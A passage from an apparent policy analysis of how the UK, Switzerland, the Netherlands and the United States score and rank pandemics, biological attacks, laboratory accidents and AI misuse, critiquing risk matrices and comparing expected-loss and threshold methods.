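Expected deaths are the number of deaths multiplied by the chance that they happen, or the average toll if the same five years could run many times. On this measure risk B is 2.5 times as bad as risk A, because B is 250 times as deadly and A is 100 times as likely. A planner looking at the matrix would still put A first, because A is three bands higher on likelihood and both risks are in the same impact band, which hides the difference in deaths.

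### From a matrix to a ranking

A matrix gives each risk two scores, but a ranking needs a single order. Many organisations multiply the scores, which gives risk A 20 points and risk B 5. This is a mistake on scales like the UK's, where each step up means roughly five times the chance or five times the deaths. Adding the scores follows expected deaths more closely.

For example, 2,200 deaths at a chance of 0.09% and 90 deaths at a chance of 2.2% both come to about two expected deaths. The first risk scores 5 for deaths and 1 for likelihood, and the second scores 3 for each. Both sums are 6, but the products are 5 and 9, so multiplying ranks the rare, severe risk lower. Adding would still rank risk B below risk A, by 6 points to 9, because deaths beyond the top of the scale add no points.

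The UK government has not published a rule for combining its two scores into a single ranking. Its 2026 list of the most significant risks does not follow the matrix exactly. The list includes larger-scale CBRN attacks but not risks 27 and 28, which are in the same cell. It also includes smaller-scale CBRN attacks, which have an impact score of only 2, but not the other three risks in their cell. Officials must have used some judgement beyond the scores, which is sensible, but they have not explained it.

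The grid is also least informative about rare catastrophes, because the lowest likelihood band has no lower limit and the highest impact band has no upper limit. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 1,001 people and a 0.19% chance of killing 20 million fall in the same cell, although the expected deaths are 0.001 and 38,000. In the middle cell, where both scores are 3, the highest possible number of expected deaths is only about 24 times the lowest.

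### Cox's criticism and the case for the matrix

The American risk analyst Tony Cox made the best-known case against risk matrices in "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" (2008). He argued that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller of two. People may also rate the same risk differently, because they have to interpret the categories. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, in which the categories of an American military safety standard rank two environmental hazards in the wrong order.

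Cox's most serious objection is that a matrix can be worse than choosing at random when the likelihood of risks falls as their harm rises. Suppose a four-cell grid scores likelihood and harm from 0 to 1, with the border between "low" and "high" at 0.5. A risk with a likelihood of 0.375 and a harm of 0.375 is low on both, and its expected harm is 0.14. A risk with a likelihood of 0.6 and a harm of 0.15 gets a higher rating because its likelihood is high, but its expected harm is only 0.09.

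If likelihood and harm always add up to 0.75, the same thing happens with every such pair, because every risk in the low–low cell has a greater expected harm than every risk outside it. Reversing the ranking would always give better results, and tossing a coin would give the right answer half the time.

The deadliest national risks are mostly rare, but a pandemic scores high on both likelihood and impact, so any reasonable rule would put it near the top. A risk matrix is fairly reliable when one risk is clearly worse than another on both measures, but unreliable when officials have to weigh greater harm against lower likelihood, as they do with a large biological attack or a pandemic that starts in a laboratory.

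Defenders of risk matrices usually say that they help people plan and were never meant to rank risks precisely. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that matrices have many limitations but values the discussion they provoke, which he thinks is sometimes more useful than the rating. The UK system gives this defence some support because, according to the Cabinet Office, the government plans for every risk in the NSRA, including those placed low on the matrix.

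The UK government tells businesses and emergency planners that its standard scales let them compare threats "accurately" and prioritise their actions. Cox's criticism of risk matrices matters little when officials use a matrix as a checklist and to prompt debate, but it is a good reason not to use one to decide which rare, catastrophic risk should get funding first.

### The House of Lords inquiry of 2021

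*Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee report, also found the UK's National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) biased against risks with low likelihood and high impact. The committee heard from 85 witnesses and read a restricted version of the NSRA, so it knew more about the assessment than most of its critics. It warned that scoring risks by likelihood and impact could mislead officials and give them false confidence in their priorities. It wanted the government to replace the assessment with something more dynamic and more closely tied to preparation.

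COVID-19 was their main example. The government had ranked pandemics in its highest tier of security risks for a decade, but its 2017 public register projected up to 100 deaths from a new infectious disease. When peers debated the report in January 2023, the opening speaker put the COVID-19 death toll at 211,000 (Parallel Parliament, 2023). He also recalled an official telling the committee that other governments saw the UK's assessment as a "gold standard".

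This failure came more from the scenario than from the matrix. If officials expect 100 deaths from a disease that could kill 211,000 people, no ranking method will correct the mistake. Risk assessments therefore need a wider range of scenarios as well as a better rule for comparing rare risks.

Boris Johnson's government replied to the committee in *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*. Officials have since kept the matrix and its two scores, for likelihood and impact, which the committee distrusted most, but they have changed much of the process around them. They now update the NSRA several times a year, publish an analysis of chronic risks and take advice from eight standing panels of outside experts, each with an independent chair.

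### Expected loss

Ranking by expected loss would place laboratory release much higher on the list. The official scenario, which stops at a local outbreak, would cause at most about 0.08 expected deaths, assuming 40 deaths and a 0.2% chance. A leak that caused the official pandemic scenario would kill 840,000 people. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a leak would mean 84 expected deaths, about 1,000 times as many as the local outbreak. The pandemic would account for most of the expected deaths unless its chance were below about 1 in 10 million. An assessor using expected loss would therefore have to include pandemics caused by leaks in the laboratory entry, and exclude them from the pandemic entry to avoid counting them twice.

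Engineered pathogens would rank higher for the same reason. A virus with a 0.01% chance of killing three million people in Britain would count as 300 expected deaths, more than risk A, even though it is 1,000 times less likely.

For AI misuse, the relevant figure is the expected loss with AI minus the expected loss without it. Suppose AI raises the chance of an attack that would kill 500,000 people from 0.5% to 0.6%. The UK likelihood score stays at 2, but expected deaths rise by 500. Officials could also add up AI's contribution to biological attacks, cyber attacks and fraud if they had a common unit for lives, money and disruption, but they cannot do this with matrix scores.

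Comparing risks by expected loss requires probabilities, which are partly guesses for biological attacks. It also treats 500 certain deaths and a 0.1% chance of 500,000 deaths as equally bad. A government could reasonably spend more to avoid the second, because an event that kills 500,000 people might overwhelm hospitals and cause further deaths that the estimate missed.

### A threshold for planning

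Officials could avoid much of the argument over probabilities by planning for any risk whose harm exceeds a set level, however unlikely it is. The committee's 2021 definition of an extreme risk fits this approach because it describes widespread damage to society that would compromise the government's main objectives, without mentioning likelihood. The government partly follows this approach too, as the Cabinet Office takes a leading role, alongside the responsible department, in preparing for the most serious risks that could affect the whole of society.

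An engineered pathogen capable of causing a pandemic would pass almost any such threshold. Laboratory release would fail in its present form, but would pass if the risk owner added a scenario in which the outbreak spreads. AI misuse has no fixed level of harm to compare with the threshold, so officials would have to ask whether AI could make a particular attack harmful enough to pass.

A threshold does not rank the risks above it, and it still needs a minimum likelihood to exclude fanciful ones. Even a very low minimum can exclude serious risks. The UK's old minimum of 1 in 100,000 a year would exclude a slightly less likely event that could kill 20 million people, which is equivalent to almost 200 expected deaths a year. A threshold is therefore better for deciding which risks must have a serious plan than for dividing a budget among them.

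### Uncertainty and speed of change

The UK shows how uncertain each score is but publishes no rule for using that uncertainty to set priorities. A cautious government could rank each risk by the upper end of its plausible range. Biological attack with an engineered pathogen would probably rise most, because even the middle half of the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected for a large human-caused outbreak spanned a factor of 200. Laboratory release would also rise, because records of laboratory accidents are so incomplete.

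The problem with this rule is that a department could move its risk up the list by studying it less, and a new threat would tend to outrank a familiar one simply because there was little data on it.

Uncertainty in a risk estimate can help a government decide whether to fund more research. Suppose a safeguard costs £100 million and would halve the chance of a disaster costing £100 billion. On average, it pays for itself if that chance is above 0.2%. If expert estimates run from 0.05% to 1%, a study that narrows the range could change the decision and may be worth several million pounds. If every estimate is above 0.2%, the government should buy the safeguard without waiting for the study.

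Some of the information needed to compare these risks would be fairly easy to collect. The government could require laboratories to report accidents and count how many laboratories work with contagious pathogens. It is much harder to find out whether a hostile state intends to use an engineered pathogen, and more scientific research would not settle that question.

Ranking risks by how fast they are changing gives a different order. A threat whose annual probability starts at 0.1% and doubles every year will overtake a steady 1% threat in its fifth year. AI misuse would rank higher on this measure because new models appear every few months. Engineered pathogens would also rise as design tools improve and become easier to use. The risk of a laboratory release would usually change more slowly, because high-containment laboratories take years to build and officials know about them in advance.

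How fast a risk is growing is a good guide to how often officials should reassess it. A fast-growing risk can still be small, though, and few things keep doubling for long.

### Vulnerability and the cost of countermeasures

Officials could also prioritise the emergencies that the UK is least able to cope with. Counting factories and stockpiles helps them assess this without guessing what an attacker wants. The House of Lords' *Are we ready?* (2026) reports that the UK imports 80% of the active ingredient for penicillin antibiotics from China. The last antibiotic plant in the UK closed in 2025.

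Doctors use antibiotics against bacterial diseases such as anthrax and plague, so an attack with engineered bacteria would be harder to handle if a halt in trade with China had cut the supply of these drugs. The response to a viral attack would depend more on vaccines and antivirals. Vulnerability to a laboratory release depends largely on whether there is a treatment for the pathogen.

For AI misuse, the weak points are mostly the targets of cyber attacks. Nine companies supply 94.5% of British retail food through 131 distribution hubs, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Warns UK Is Underprepared for Cyber Attacks*. An attacker who used AI to strike several of them at once could do serious damage. But assessors cannot tell from weak points alone whether anyone will attack them, and publishing a detailed list would help those who did.

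Each of these criteria ranks risks, but ministers have to choose between measures for reducing them. In the earlier example, a £50 million programme that halved risk A would save 100 expected lives at £500,000 each. A £500 million programme that cut risk B by a fifth would also save 100 expected lives, but at £5 million each. The government should fund the programme for A first, even though B has the larger expected loss. Cox also objects that the categories of a risk matrix do not include what a countermeasure costs or achieves, so they cannot be used to decide how to spend money well.

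Ranking measures by cost would probably favour better accident reporting in laboratories, which needs little equipment. Ranking them by how many dangers each one reduces would favour vaccines and cleaner indoor air, which help against airborne pathogens of any origin. Safeguards on AI systems can reduce both biological and cyber attacks, while screening orders for synthetic DNA reduces only biological ones.

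A countermeasure against one danger can increase another. The Cabinet Office's 2025 plan includes over £1 billion for high-containment laboratories, which scientists need to identify and study dangerous pathogens. The money should make accidents less likely if it replaces ageing buildings, but any additional laboratories that work with contagious pathogens would create more opportunities for an escape. Officials should count both effects when they judge the value of the spending.

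### Longer time horizons

A rare risk is more likely to occur over a longer period, but it can still be far less likely than a common one. Over 50 years at a constant rate, risk B's chance rises from 0.1% to about 1%, and risk A's from 10% to about 65%.

Using a longer assessment period matters much more when a risk is growing. If B has a 0.1% chance of happening in the first five years, and that chance doubles in each later five-year period, its chance over 30 years is about 6%, compared with 0.6% at a constant rate. A longer period would therefore raise the likelihood of AI misuse and engineered pathogens relative to stable risks if capabilities keep spreading, and that of laboratory release if the number of laboratories keeps growing.

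Thirty-year forecasts of AI are little better than speculation, so a single score for that period would be misleading. Officials could instead describe a few possible rates of AI growth and see which preparations make sense under most of them.

In a 2023 article in *Risk Analysis*, the New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson used a demonstration set of risks to show that the time horizon, the discount rate for future harm, the choice of scenario and the decision rule all affect how risks compare. They argued that national assessments seldom explain or justify these assumptions.

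Boyd and Wilson also found that national assessments omit almost all of the largest risks, those that threaten the whole world or the survival of humanity. They then applied significant discount rates and counted harm only to people already alive. Both assumptions should have made these risks look less important, but the risks still looked far more important than their absence from national registers would suggest.

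One recommendation is that governments discuss their assumptions with experts and an informed public before ranking risks. This could help with questions of value, such as how much to spend on protecting people 50 years from now. It would help less with estimating the likelihood of a biological attack, because much of the evidence is secret and experts disagree.

### Planning for common consequences

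The exact order of risks matters less when one preparation helps with many of them. Suppose four unrelated dangers would each fill the country's hospitals, and each has an estimated 2% chance of happening within five years. The chance of at least one is about 7.8%. If one of the estimates is four times too high, and the true chance is 0.5%, the chance of at least one falls only to about 6.4%, so the case for extra hospital capacity is nearly as strong.

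The government calls this the "all hazards" approach and uses it alongside plans for particular risks. The 2021 committee wanted the government to move further from forecasting separate risks towards general resilience. This is good advice for pandemics, since hospitals need much the same preparations whatever a pandemic's origin.

A single probability for pandemics from all causes is not enough to judge a prevention measure. Suppose the chance of a pandemic is 9%, and better laboratory safety would halve the part that comes from laboratory accidents. If accidents account for a third of the 9%, the measure lowers the chance of a pandemic by 1.5 percentage points. If they account for a tenth, it lowers the chance by 0.45 points, less than a third as much.

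The response to an outbreak depends partly on its cause. Besides the treatment of patients, a deliberate release requires the police to find the attacker before another attack, and a leak may require inspectors to close a laboratory. A plan that doesn't distinguish between causes will leave these tasks out.

Shared capabilities can also run out, because one specialist team can cover several emergencies only if they happen at different times. Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, told peers in July 2026 that Britain has excellent emergency forces but not many of them, and tends to use the same ones every time. His remarks appear in the House of Lords' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), a transcript that neither witnesses nor members had been able to correct.

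### The National Resilience Committee of 2026

The risk of several emergencies at once was a main concern of the second Lords inquiry. Peers appointed the National Resilience Committee on 27 January 2026, with a deadline of 30 November (Hazards Forum, 2026). The committee reported on 16 November, calling the government complacent and criticising plans that deal with one crisis at a time instead of a "polycrisis", in which several happen together or set each other off.

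A risk matrix that scores each emergency separately can give two emergencies the same scores whether or not one is likely to set off the other. If each has a 5% chance of happening within five years and they are independent, the chance that both happen in that period is 0.25%. But if the first has a 50% chance of setting off the second within that period, the chance of both is at least 2.5%.

Williams (2026) reports in *Are we ready?* that the committee recommended assessing scenarios in which risks interact, in both the NSRA and the NRR. It also wanted the government to include emerging threats in its assessments and exercises instead of treating them as distant or hypothetical. Williams works for a consultancy that has helped the Cabinet Office analyse interacting risks, so he has an interest in the first recommendation, but it would help with AI misuse in particular because better AI can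 make several kinds of attack more likely at once. The committee also cited the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, who has said that AI is "supercharging" risks from cyber attacks to the development of biological weapons. This is a serious warning from someone with access to secret intelligence, but it doesn't include a probability that assessors could use.

The committee's main proposal was a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, supported by a senior official. Evidence from its hearings suggests why peers cared more about who is in charge than about how risks are scored. Ed de Minckwitz, a former chief of staff to the deputy prime minister, said that ministers can note a risk without acting on it, because it is hard to prove afterwards whether they acted. This problem is worst for rare catastrophes, because a minister who ignores a risk with a 0.1% chance of occurring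 over five years will almost certainly leave office before anyone finds out that this was a mistake.

De Minckwitz suggested measuring preparedness so that Parliament could compare a department's position over time. This would work for biological threats, where officials could report vaccine stocks, laboratory inspections or the share of DNA orders that suppliers screen. These figures can improve or worsen each year even when no attack or leak happens.

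The UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) lists nine key recommendations, none of which would change how officials score a rare catastrophe or compare it with a more common disaster. A resilience minister would therefore start with the same risk matrix. The Cabinet Office has said it will review the recommendations.

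## How other countries place the same threats

Switzerland allows the closest comparison with the UK because it publishes a separate file on every hazard it scores. The Federal Office for Civil Protection (BABS in German) updates the national assessment every five years. The latest edition, *Katastrophen und Notlagen Schweiz 2025* ("Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland 2025"), appeared in February 2026 and covers 44 hazards. They include a pandemic, an accident at a biological facility and three kinds of biological attack, but not AI misuse.

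Swiss officials based their method partly on the British and Dutch ones, with some changes. They outline each hazard at three levels of severity ("considerable", "large" and "extreme") and score only the large one, which has to matter to the whole country. Experts then estimate how often an accident or natural disaster of that size would happen. For deliberate acts, they instead judge how plausible the scenario is.

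The ranking is based on expected loss, which is the yearly frequency multiplied by the damage in Swiss francs. Deliberate acts have no assigned frequency, so they are not ranked.

### Pandemic in first place

In the Swiss pandemic scenario, an unknown pathogen spreads around the world after one to three months' warning. A first wave infects 25% of the population. Of those infected, 2% need hospital care and 0.4% die. In a population of 9 million, that means about 45,000 people in hospital and 9,000 deaths. A vaccine arrives after four to six months.

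BABS expects such a pandemic about once in 30 years and puts the damage at 100–300 billion francs. The expected loss is about 8.8 billion francs a year, the highest of the 33 non-deliberate hazards. A major power cut is expected about as often, but its expected loss is 260 million francs a year.

The estimated likelihood and damage are both higher than in the 2020 edition. The damage estimate rose partly because officials now assume an unknown pathogen, for which a vaccine would take longer to develop. The UK made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped planning only for influenza.

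BABS attributes the higher likelihood mainly to global travel and trade, closer contact between people and animals, and climate change. These reasons do not include laboratories, attacks or AI. BABS's *Pandemie*, the file on this hazard, defines a pandemic by how widely a disease spreads, so one that began with a leak or an attack would also count. But the estimate seems to rest mostly on natural outbreaks. BABS also gives COVID-19 as an example of an animal disease that became a pandemic, although its origin is still disputed.

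### Three biological attacks

The Swiss assessment has separate entries for attacks with viruses, bacteria and toxins, while the UK publishes only average scores for groups of CBRN attacks.

In the virus scenario, an attacker releases smallpox at a busy travel fair and infects about 50 people. Doctors mistake the first cases for chickenpox and confirm smallpox only on the 18th day. The disease spreads to the victims' contacts and, in a few cases, to those people's own contacts. Contact tracing, quarantine and vaccination stop the outbreak, and no new cases appear after 90 days.

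BABS rates the damage from this attack lower than in 2020 because officials no longer assume that it leads to a global pandemic. The lower rating is not evidence that smallpox has become less dangerous. *Anschlag mit Viren*, BABS's file on virus attacks, warns that some viruses can spread quickly and harm many more people than the attacker reaches directly. As with the UK's laboratory scenario, the official scenario ends before that happens. This avoids counting a pandemic twice, but it leaves Switzerland without a scored scenario for a pandemic that begins with an attack.

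In the bacterial scenario, someone mails a letter containing anthrax to an embassy in Bern. Postal staff notice that it is leaking before delivery, exposed people receive preventive treatment, and the contaminated buildings stay closed for up to a year. Experts now find this attack less plausible than in 2020, because they think anthrax has become much harder to obtain or produce. They also expect less disruption, since the post can be rerouted.

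In the toxin scenario, about 200 people at a conference are poisoned and about eight of them die. BABS considers this one of the more plausible deliberate acts, though less damaging than several others. Armed conflict would do the most damage, followed by a radioactive "dirty bomb" and an attack with conventional explosives.

All three biological scenarios use agents that have existed for a long time, and none involves an engineered pathogen. They can show whether hospitals are ready to recognise smallpox, but they are little help in preparing for a disease with no vaccine or test.

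### The Swiss laboratory accident

BABS's *Unfall B-Betrieb* (2026) covers accidents at biological facilities such as research laboratories, biotech companies and diagnostic centres. In the scored scenario, a worker at a level 3 laboratory spills a sample of the SARS virus and is infected because his mask is faulty. Two days later he feels unwell but does not connect this with the spill. He visits a care home, where residents fall ill, and he tells the hospital about the accident only after hearing about the first case.

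Officials trace the patients' contacts, and then the contacts of those contacts. One or two people die and about 15 need hospital treatment. About 15,000 others need tests, advice or psychological support, and some of them only imagine they have symptoms. The response costs about 10 million francs, and the economy loses another 20 million through reduced tourism and staff absence. The last patient leaves hospital six weeks after the accident.

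The Swiss scenario is a more believable account of a leak than the UK's, in which the authorities quickly identify the pathogen and have drugs that work against it. The Swiss worker makes the kind of mistake that can defeat several safeguards at once, although the outbreak is still contained, as in the UK's scenario.

BABS also describes a worse scenario, at the extreme level, in which a newly discovered and highly dangerous pathogen escapes from a level 3 or level 4 laboratory and people and objects spread it further. Officials have not scored this scenario or specified whether it could become a pandemic.

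The five past accidents in the file suggest other gaps. In 2014, 45 litres of concentrated polio virus entered the wastewater system of a vaccine maker in Belgium, though later downstream water samples were negative. In 2007, a leaking drain at a British animal health institute in Pirbright caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. Officials had 1,578 animals killed and found 278 of them infected. Both releases involved wastewater, but BABS excludes contamination of drinking water and wastewater at all three levels of severity.

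Another of the accidents was far larger than the scored scenario. In 2019, poor disinfection at a biopharmaceutical plant in Lanzhou, China, let *Brucella* bacteria escape into the air, and the wind carried them to nearby homes and academic institutions. More than 10,000 people had caught brucellosis by November 2020. The disease rarely spreads between people, so the case shows that a leak can harm thousands of people without starting a pandemic.

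BABS plots the frequency of the laboratory accident on a chart but gives no figure in the text. The accident is not among the nine hazards with the highest expected loss, and its low cost is enough to explain why. BABS values each death at 7.4 million francs, so two deaths, the response and the lost output come to about 45 million francs, excluding other harm. Earthquakes rank eighth, with an expected loss of about 130 million francs a year, so a 45-million-franc accident would have to happen about three times a year to match them.

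A laboratory leak that caused the Swiss pandemic scenario would matter much more than the contained outbreak. The scenario would cost about 260 billion francs, so even if such a leak happened only once in 10,000 years (a figure used only for illustration), the expected loss would be 26 million francs a year. The contained outbreak would have to happen more than once every two years to equal that. The laboratory's place in a franc-based ranking therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the outbreak stays small.

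### AI as a trend

BABS discusses AI as a trend that could change other risks. It warns that combining AI with robotics and biotechnology creates considerable dangers as well as opportunities. It gives the example of a coordinated cyber attack on energy suppliers but does not discuss AI-designed pathogens. Its chart of how trends affect selected hazards includes digitalisation and autonomous robots but has no separate category for AI.

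The scored scenario nearest to AI misuse is a five-month cyber attack. The attackers spread false reports through media companies' websites, then disrupt public services and finally banks, and the stock exchange closes for two days. An attacker could use AI at each stage, but BABS does not estimate how much difference it would make. Like the UK, Switzerland has no scored scenario for AI misuse and treats it as something that affects other risks.

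The way the Swiss choose hazards may have favoured familiar ones. The three hazards they added in 2025 were rockslides, surface flooding after heavy rain, and a shortage of natural gas, all of which officials considered important because of recent events. AI misuse has not caused a comparable disaster in Switzerland. But BABS can include a hazard for its potential alone, and its list has a file on a 20-metre meteoroid exploding over a populated area, so the lack of a past disaster is not enough reason to leave out AI misuse. A better reason is that AI would mostly make existing attacks easier, though the Swiss would then need to show its effect in the scores for those attacks.

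Governments can also reach opposite conclusions about the same technology. Switzerland removed its scenario for the complete failure of a data centre, partly because cloud services had made the scenario outdated, while the UK added disruption to data infrastructure to its register in 2026.

### The assessments side by side

In the table, "not listed" means that the published assessment has no separate scored entry, and "not public" means that a score exists but is secret. "Not examined" means that there may or may not be an entry. UK scores give impact first and likelihood second.

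| Assessment | Pandemic | Biological attack | Laboratory accident | AI misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2026 | 5 / 4 | Own score not public | 2 / 1 | Not listed; AI is a chronic risk |
| Switzerland, 2025 edition | First by expected loss; once in about 30 years | Three entries, scored by plausibility and damage; no overall rank | Own entry; outside the top nine | Not listed; AI is a trend |
| Netherlands, 2022 | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
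| European Commission, 2025 | Listed; score not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| Norway, Sweden, Finland, New Zealand and Canada | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |

According to BABS, *Analysis of Risks Europe is Facing* (2025), by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers 47 current and emerging risks, including pandemics and cyber attacks, and focuses particularly on unlikely events that would do great harm. The centre wants a single method of risk assessment for the whole EU. BABS finds that the risks largely match those in its own analysis, although the European analysis adds dangers such as biodiversity loss and tsunamis, and the Swiss one covers more alpine hazards.

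### Why ranks do not compare

Switzerland's pandemic scenario would score the same on the UK's scale as the UK's own, with 4 for likelihood and 5 for deaths. The Swiss frequency of once in 30 years is a chance of about 16% over five years. The 9,000 Swiss deaths fall in the UK's top band, which starts just above 1,000.

But the British scenario is far deadlier. It would kill about 1.25% of the population, compared with 0.1% in the Swiss one.

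| | UK scenario | Swiss scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Share of population ill or infected | 50% | 25% |
| Share of those people who die | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| Deaths in a country of 9 million | 112,500 | 9,000 |
| UK score for deaths | 5 | 5 |

Some of this gap arises because the Swiss figures cover only a first wave and the British ones leave out the effect of countermeasures. At 7.4 million francs per death, a pandemic as deadly as the British scenario would cost Switzerland about 830 billion francs in deaths alone, nearly three times BABS's upper estimate for all pandemic damage. Pandemics rank first in Switzerland and near the top of the UK's matrix, but this does not show that the two governments expect equally severe ones.

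Ranks also depend on the number of entries. Tenth place among Switzerland's 33 hazards is not equivalent to tenth place among the UK's 87 risks, particularly when one country splits a danger into several entries that another combines. The UK matrix also has no single first place, because several risks can share a cell.

### Secrecy and authorship

Switzerland is much more open about biological attacks. It names the agent in each scenario and plots each attack separately. It judges attacks mainly on the attackers' intent and capability and on whether the attack is feasible. BABS developed this method with the intelligence service and the federal police without having to keep the result secret.

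This weakens the UK's case for publishing only averages, since an attacker cannot learn from an overall position on a chart which defence is weak. The UK may still have more to lose from openness if it faces more determined attackers. It could publish a broad plausibility rating for biological attack as a whole, without naming targets or giving a percentage.

The two countries also differ in who scores the risks. In the UK the department that owns a risk scores it, while in Switzerland groups of 7 to 20 experts make individual estimates, discuss them and agree on a value. About 265 people took part in the 2025 Swiss edition, which ended with workshops that compared the results across all hazards. A Swiss department that manages a risk therefore has less control over its score than a UK department does.

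Only 6% of those Swiss experts, about 16 people, came from science, while 68% worked for public bodies and 26% for businesses. This mix may be good for judging how a power cut would affect a canton (a Swiss state), but it is weaker for judging what AI systems or new biological methods will be able to do.

In the Netherlands, a network of institutions writes the assessment. The *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022) was written by the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, which includes the public health institute RIVM, three other research organisations, a justice research centre, and the civilian and military intelligence services. The national coordinator for counterterrorism and security commissioned it. Researchers therefore work with people who have access to secret intelligence, and no single department writes the whole assessment. Some conflicts of interest remain,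 because RIVM also advises the government on infectious disease.

### Time periods and separate scales

RIVM's *Publications* lists Dutch national risk assessments from 2016, 2019 and 2022, and a trend analysis from 2024. The 2022 assessment predates the AI advances that now concern biosecurity experts. The trend analysis partly makes up for this by listing technology as one of four areas of major change since 2022. The government planned a full update for early 2026.

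The Swiss five-year cycle has a similar weakness. BABS says its plausibility scores reflect the threat at the time of the analysis, so some could be five years old before the next full edition. BABS can add new hazards between editions, but the UK updates its assessment several times a year and so is better placed to keep up with AI.

For rare accidents, however, the Swiss scale is more informative. The UK gives its lowest likelihood score to everything rarer than about once in 2,500 years. BABS estimates that a severe nuclear power station accident would happen once in 830,000 years, and can plot it far below an event expected once in 3,000 years.

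Countries differ most in whether they rate attacks and accidents on the same scale. The UK puts both on one matrix. Switzerland's BABS scores deliberate hazards differently from others because there is little past experience of attacks and threats can change quickly. Its *Katalog der Gefährdungen* (2023), the list from which officials choose hazards to analyse, also separates the two.

The Swiss approach avoids assigning a precise probability to an attack that experts know little about, but it makes spending decisions harder. Suppose the smallpox attack would cost 5 billion francs. The expected loss would be 50 million francs a year if it happened once in 100 years, but only 500,000 francs a year if it happened once in 10,000 years. A plausibility score does not show which figure is closer to the truth, so officials cannot compare the value of preventing the attack with that of preventing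 a laboratory accident.

The UK's single matrix allows that comparison, but only by reducing weak evidence to one likelihood band. A range of possible frequencies for each attack would be better than either method, because officials could test whether a safeguard was worth its cost at both the lowest and highest frequencies.

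## How the United States assesses them

In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which deals with terrorism, borders and disasters, produced the country's first national risk assessment, the Strategic National Risk Assessment, in which it tried to estimate ranges of frequency. Officials used the assessment to set national goals for emergency preparation and revised it in 2015.

For each danger, the assessors gave a low, a best and a high estimate of how often it would happen, and did the same for most kinds of harm. They reported six kinds of harm separately: deaths, injuries and illness, direct economic loss, displacement of people from their homes, psychological distress and environmental damage. This let readers distinguish a deadly danger from a mainly expensive one, which they could not do with a single impact score.

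Even this method relied partly on categories. *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), a working draft of the revision, explains that specialists rated the environmental damage from an attack at one of four levels, from none to high, and could name a second choice if they were unsure.

Ranges are also easy to misuse. *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011* (2015), the unclassified documentation, warns that the low and high frequencies do not correspond to the low and high figures for harm. Suppose a type of accident has a yearly frequency of 1–10% and kills 10–1,000 people. Multiplying the two low figures gives 0.1 expected deaths a year, and multiplying the two high ones gives 100. But if smaller accidents are more common, the right pairs are 10% with 10 deaths and 1% with 1,000 deaths, which give a much narrower range of 1 to 10 expected deaths a year.

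### Pandemic influenza and the missing laboratory entry

The 2011 list has one entry for pandemics, which covers only influenza, as the UK's did before 2023. Officials considered a pandemic as severe as the one in 1918 to be a less likely worst case, and estimated that it would cut economic output by 4.25%, or about $625 billion. UKHSA estimates that a pandemic in Britain would cost £1.9 trillion, although Britain's economy is far smaller. The two bodies must have counted different losses or assumed very different amounts of disruption.

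Officials listed accidental releases of chemicals and radioactive material, and accidental contamination of food, but not the escape of a pathogen from a laboratory. An influenza virus that escaped and spread widely could count towards the pandemic entry, but no entry would cover a SARS virus that did the same.

AI misuse has no entry either, which is unsurprising for 2011. The list includes two kinds of cyber event, one affecting data and one affecting physical infrastructure. An attack that used AI would fit under either, as it would under the UK's cyber entries.

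### How the attack figures were made

Officials took their estimates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks from a separate DHS model, the Integrated Terrorism Risk Assessment. They defined a biological attack as one in which a hostile non-state actor acquires, weaponizes and releases a biological agent against people in the United States. Attacks on food have their own entry, so the 2001 anthrax letters would count as a biological attack and the 1984 salmonella poisonings in Oregon as an attack on food. Natural outbreaks of animal disease also have an entry, but attacks on farming do not, because officials could not make the data comparable.

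This definition includes genetically altered pathogens, so it covers engineered pathogens more clearly than the UK's published scenario does. But it leaves out states, which are the most capable attackers.

Officials also counted only successful attacks, meaning those in which the attacker releases the agent. This makes sense for calculating expected harm, since a failed plot spreads no disease, but readers cannot tell from the frequency whether attacks are rare because few people try or because most attempts fail.

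The DHS model uses probabilistic risk assessment, a method that breaks an attack into steps, gives each possible outcome a probability, multiplies along every path and adds up the results. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that somebody attempts an attack. The attacker chooses agent A 30% of the time and succeeds with it in 5% of attempts, or chooses agent B 70% of the time and succeeds in 1%. The yearly chance of a successful attack is:

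0.10 × (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.01) = 0.22%

This method lets analysts see which step matters most. Here agent A accounts for about two-thirds of the danger, although attackers choose it less often.

The weakness matters when the government acts on that result, because the model overstates the value of a new defence unless the analysts allow for attackers who adapt. If a defence makes agent A useless and attackers still choose it 30% of the time, the yearly chance falls to 0.07%. If they switch to agent B, it falls only to 0.10%.

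In 2008 a National Research Council panel made a similar criticism of an earlier version of the biological model. It advised DHS not to base decisions on the model until the department had corrected the model's faults. Officials who worked on the 2015 revision called the panel's review somewhat dated but still the most comprehensive and critical one available. DHS had three years to improve the model before the 2011 assessment, so some of the panel's criticisms may not apply to the later figures.

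The 2015 text still takes its estimates for biological attack from the 2011 model, which dates from long before chatbots could help anyone with laboratory work.

### Secrecy and the lack of review

Officials classified their estimates of how often each kind of attack occurs. They also classified the estimates of deaths, illness and economic loss from a biological attack, although the figures for displacement and environmental damage are public. Because they define risk as frequency multiplied by harm, they had to classify every comparison between an attack and a natural disaster as well, even though making those comparisons was a central goal of the project.

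A reviewer with the right clearance can reproduce the estimates, because the secret technical report lists the settings that officials used in the DHS model. But reproducing them does not show whether the inputs, such as the chance of success, were right.

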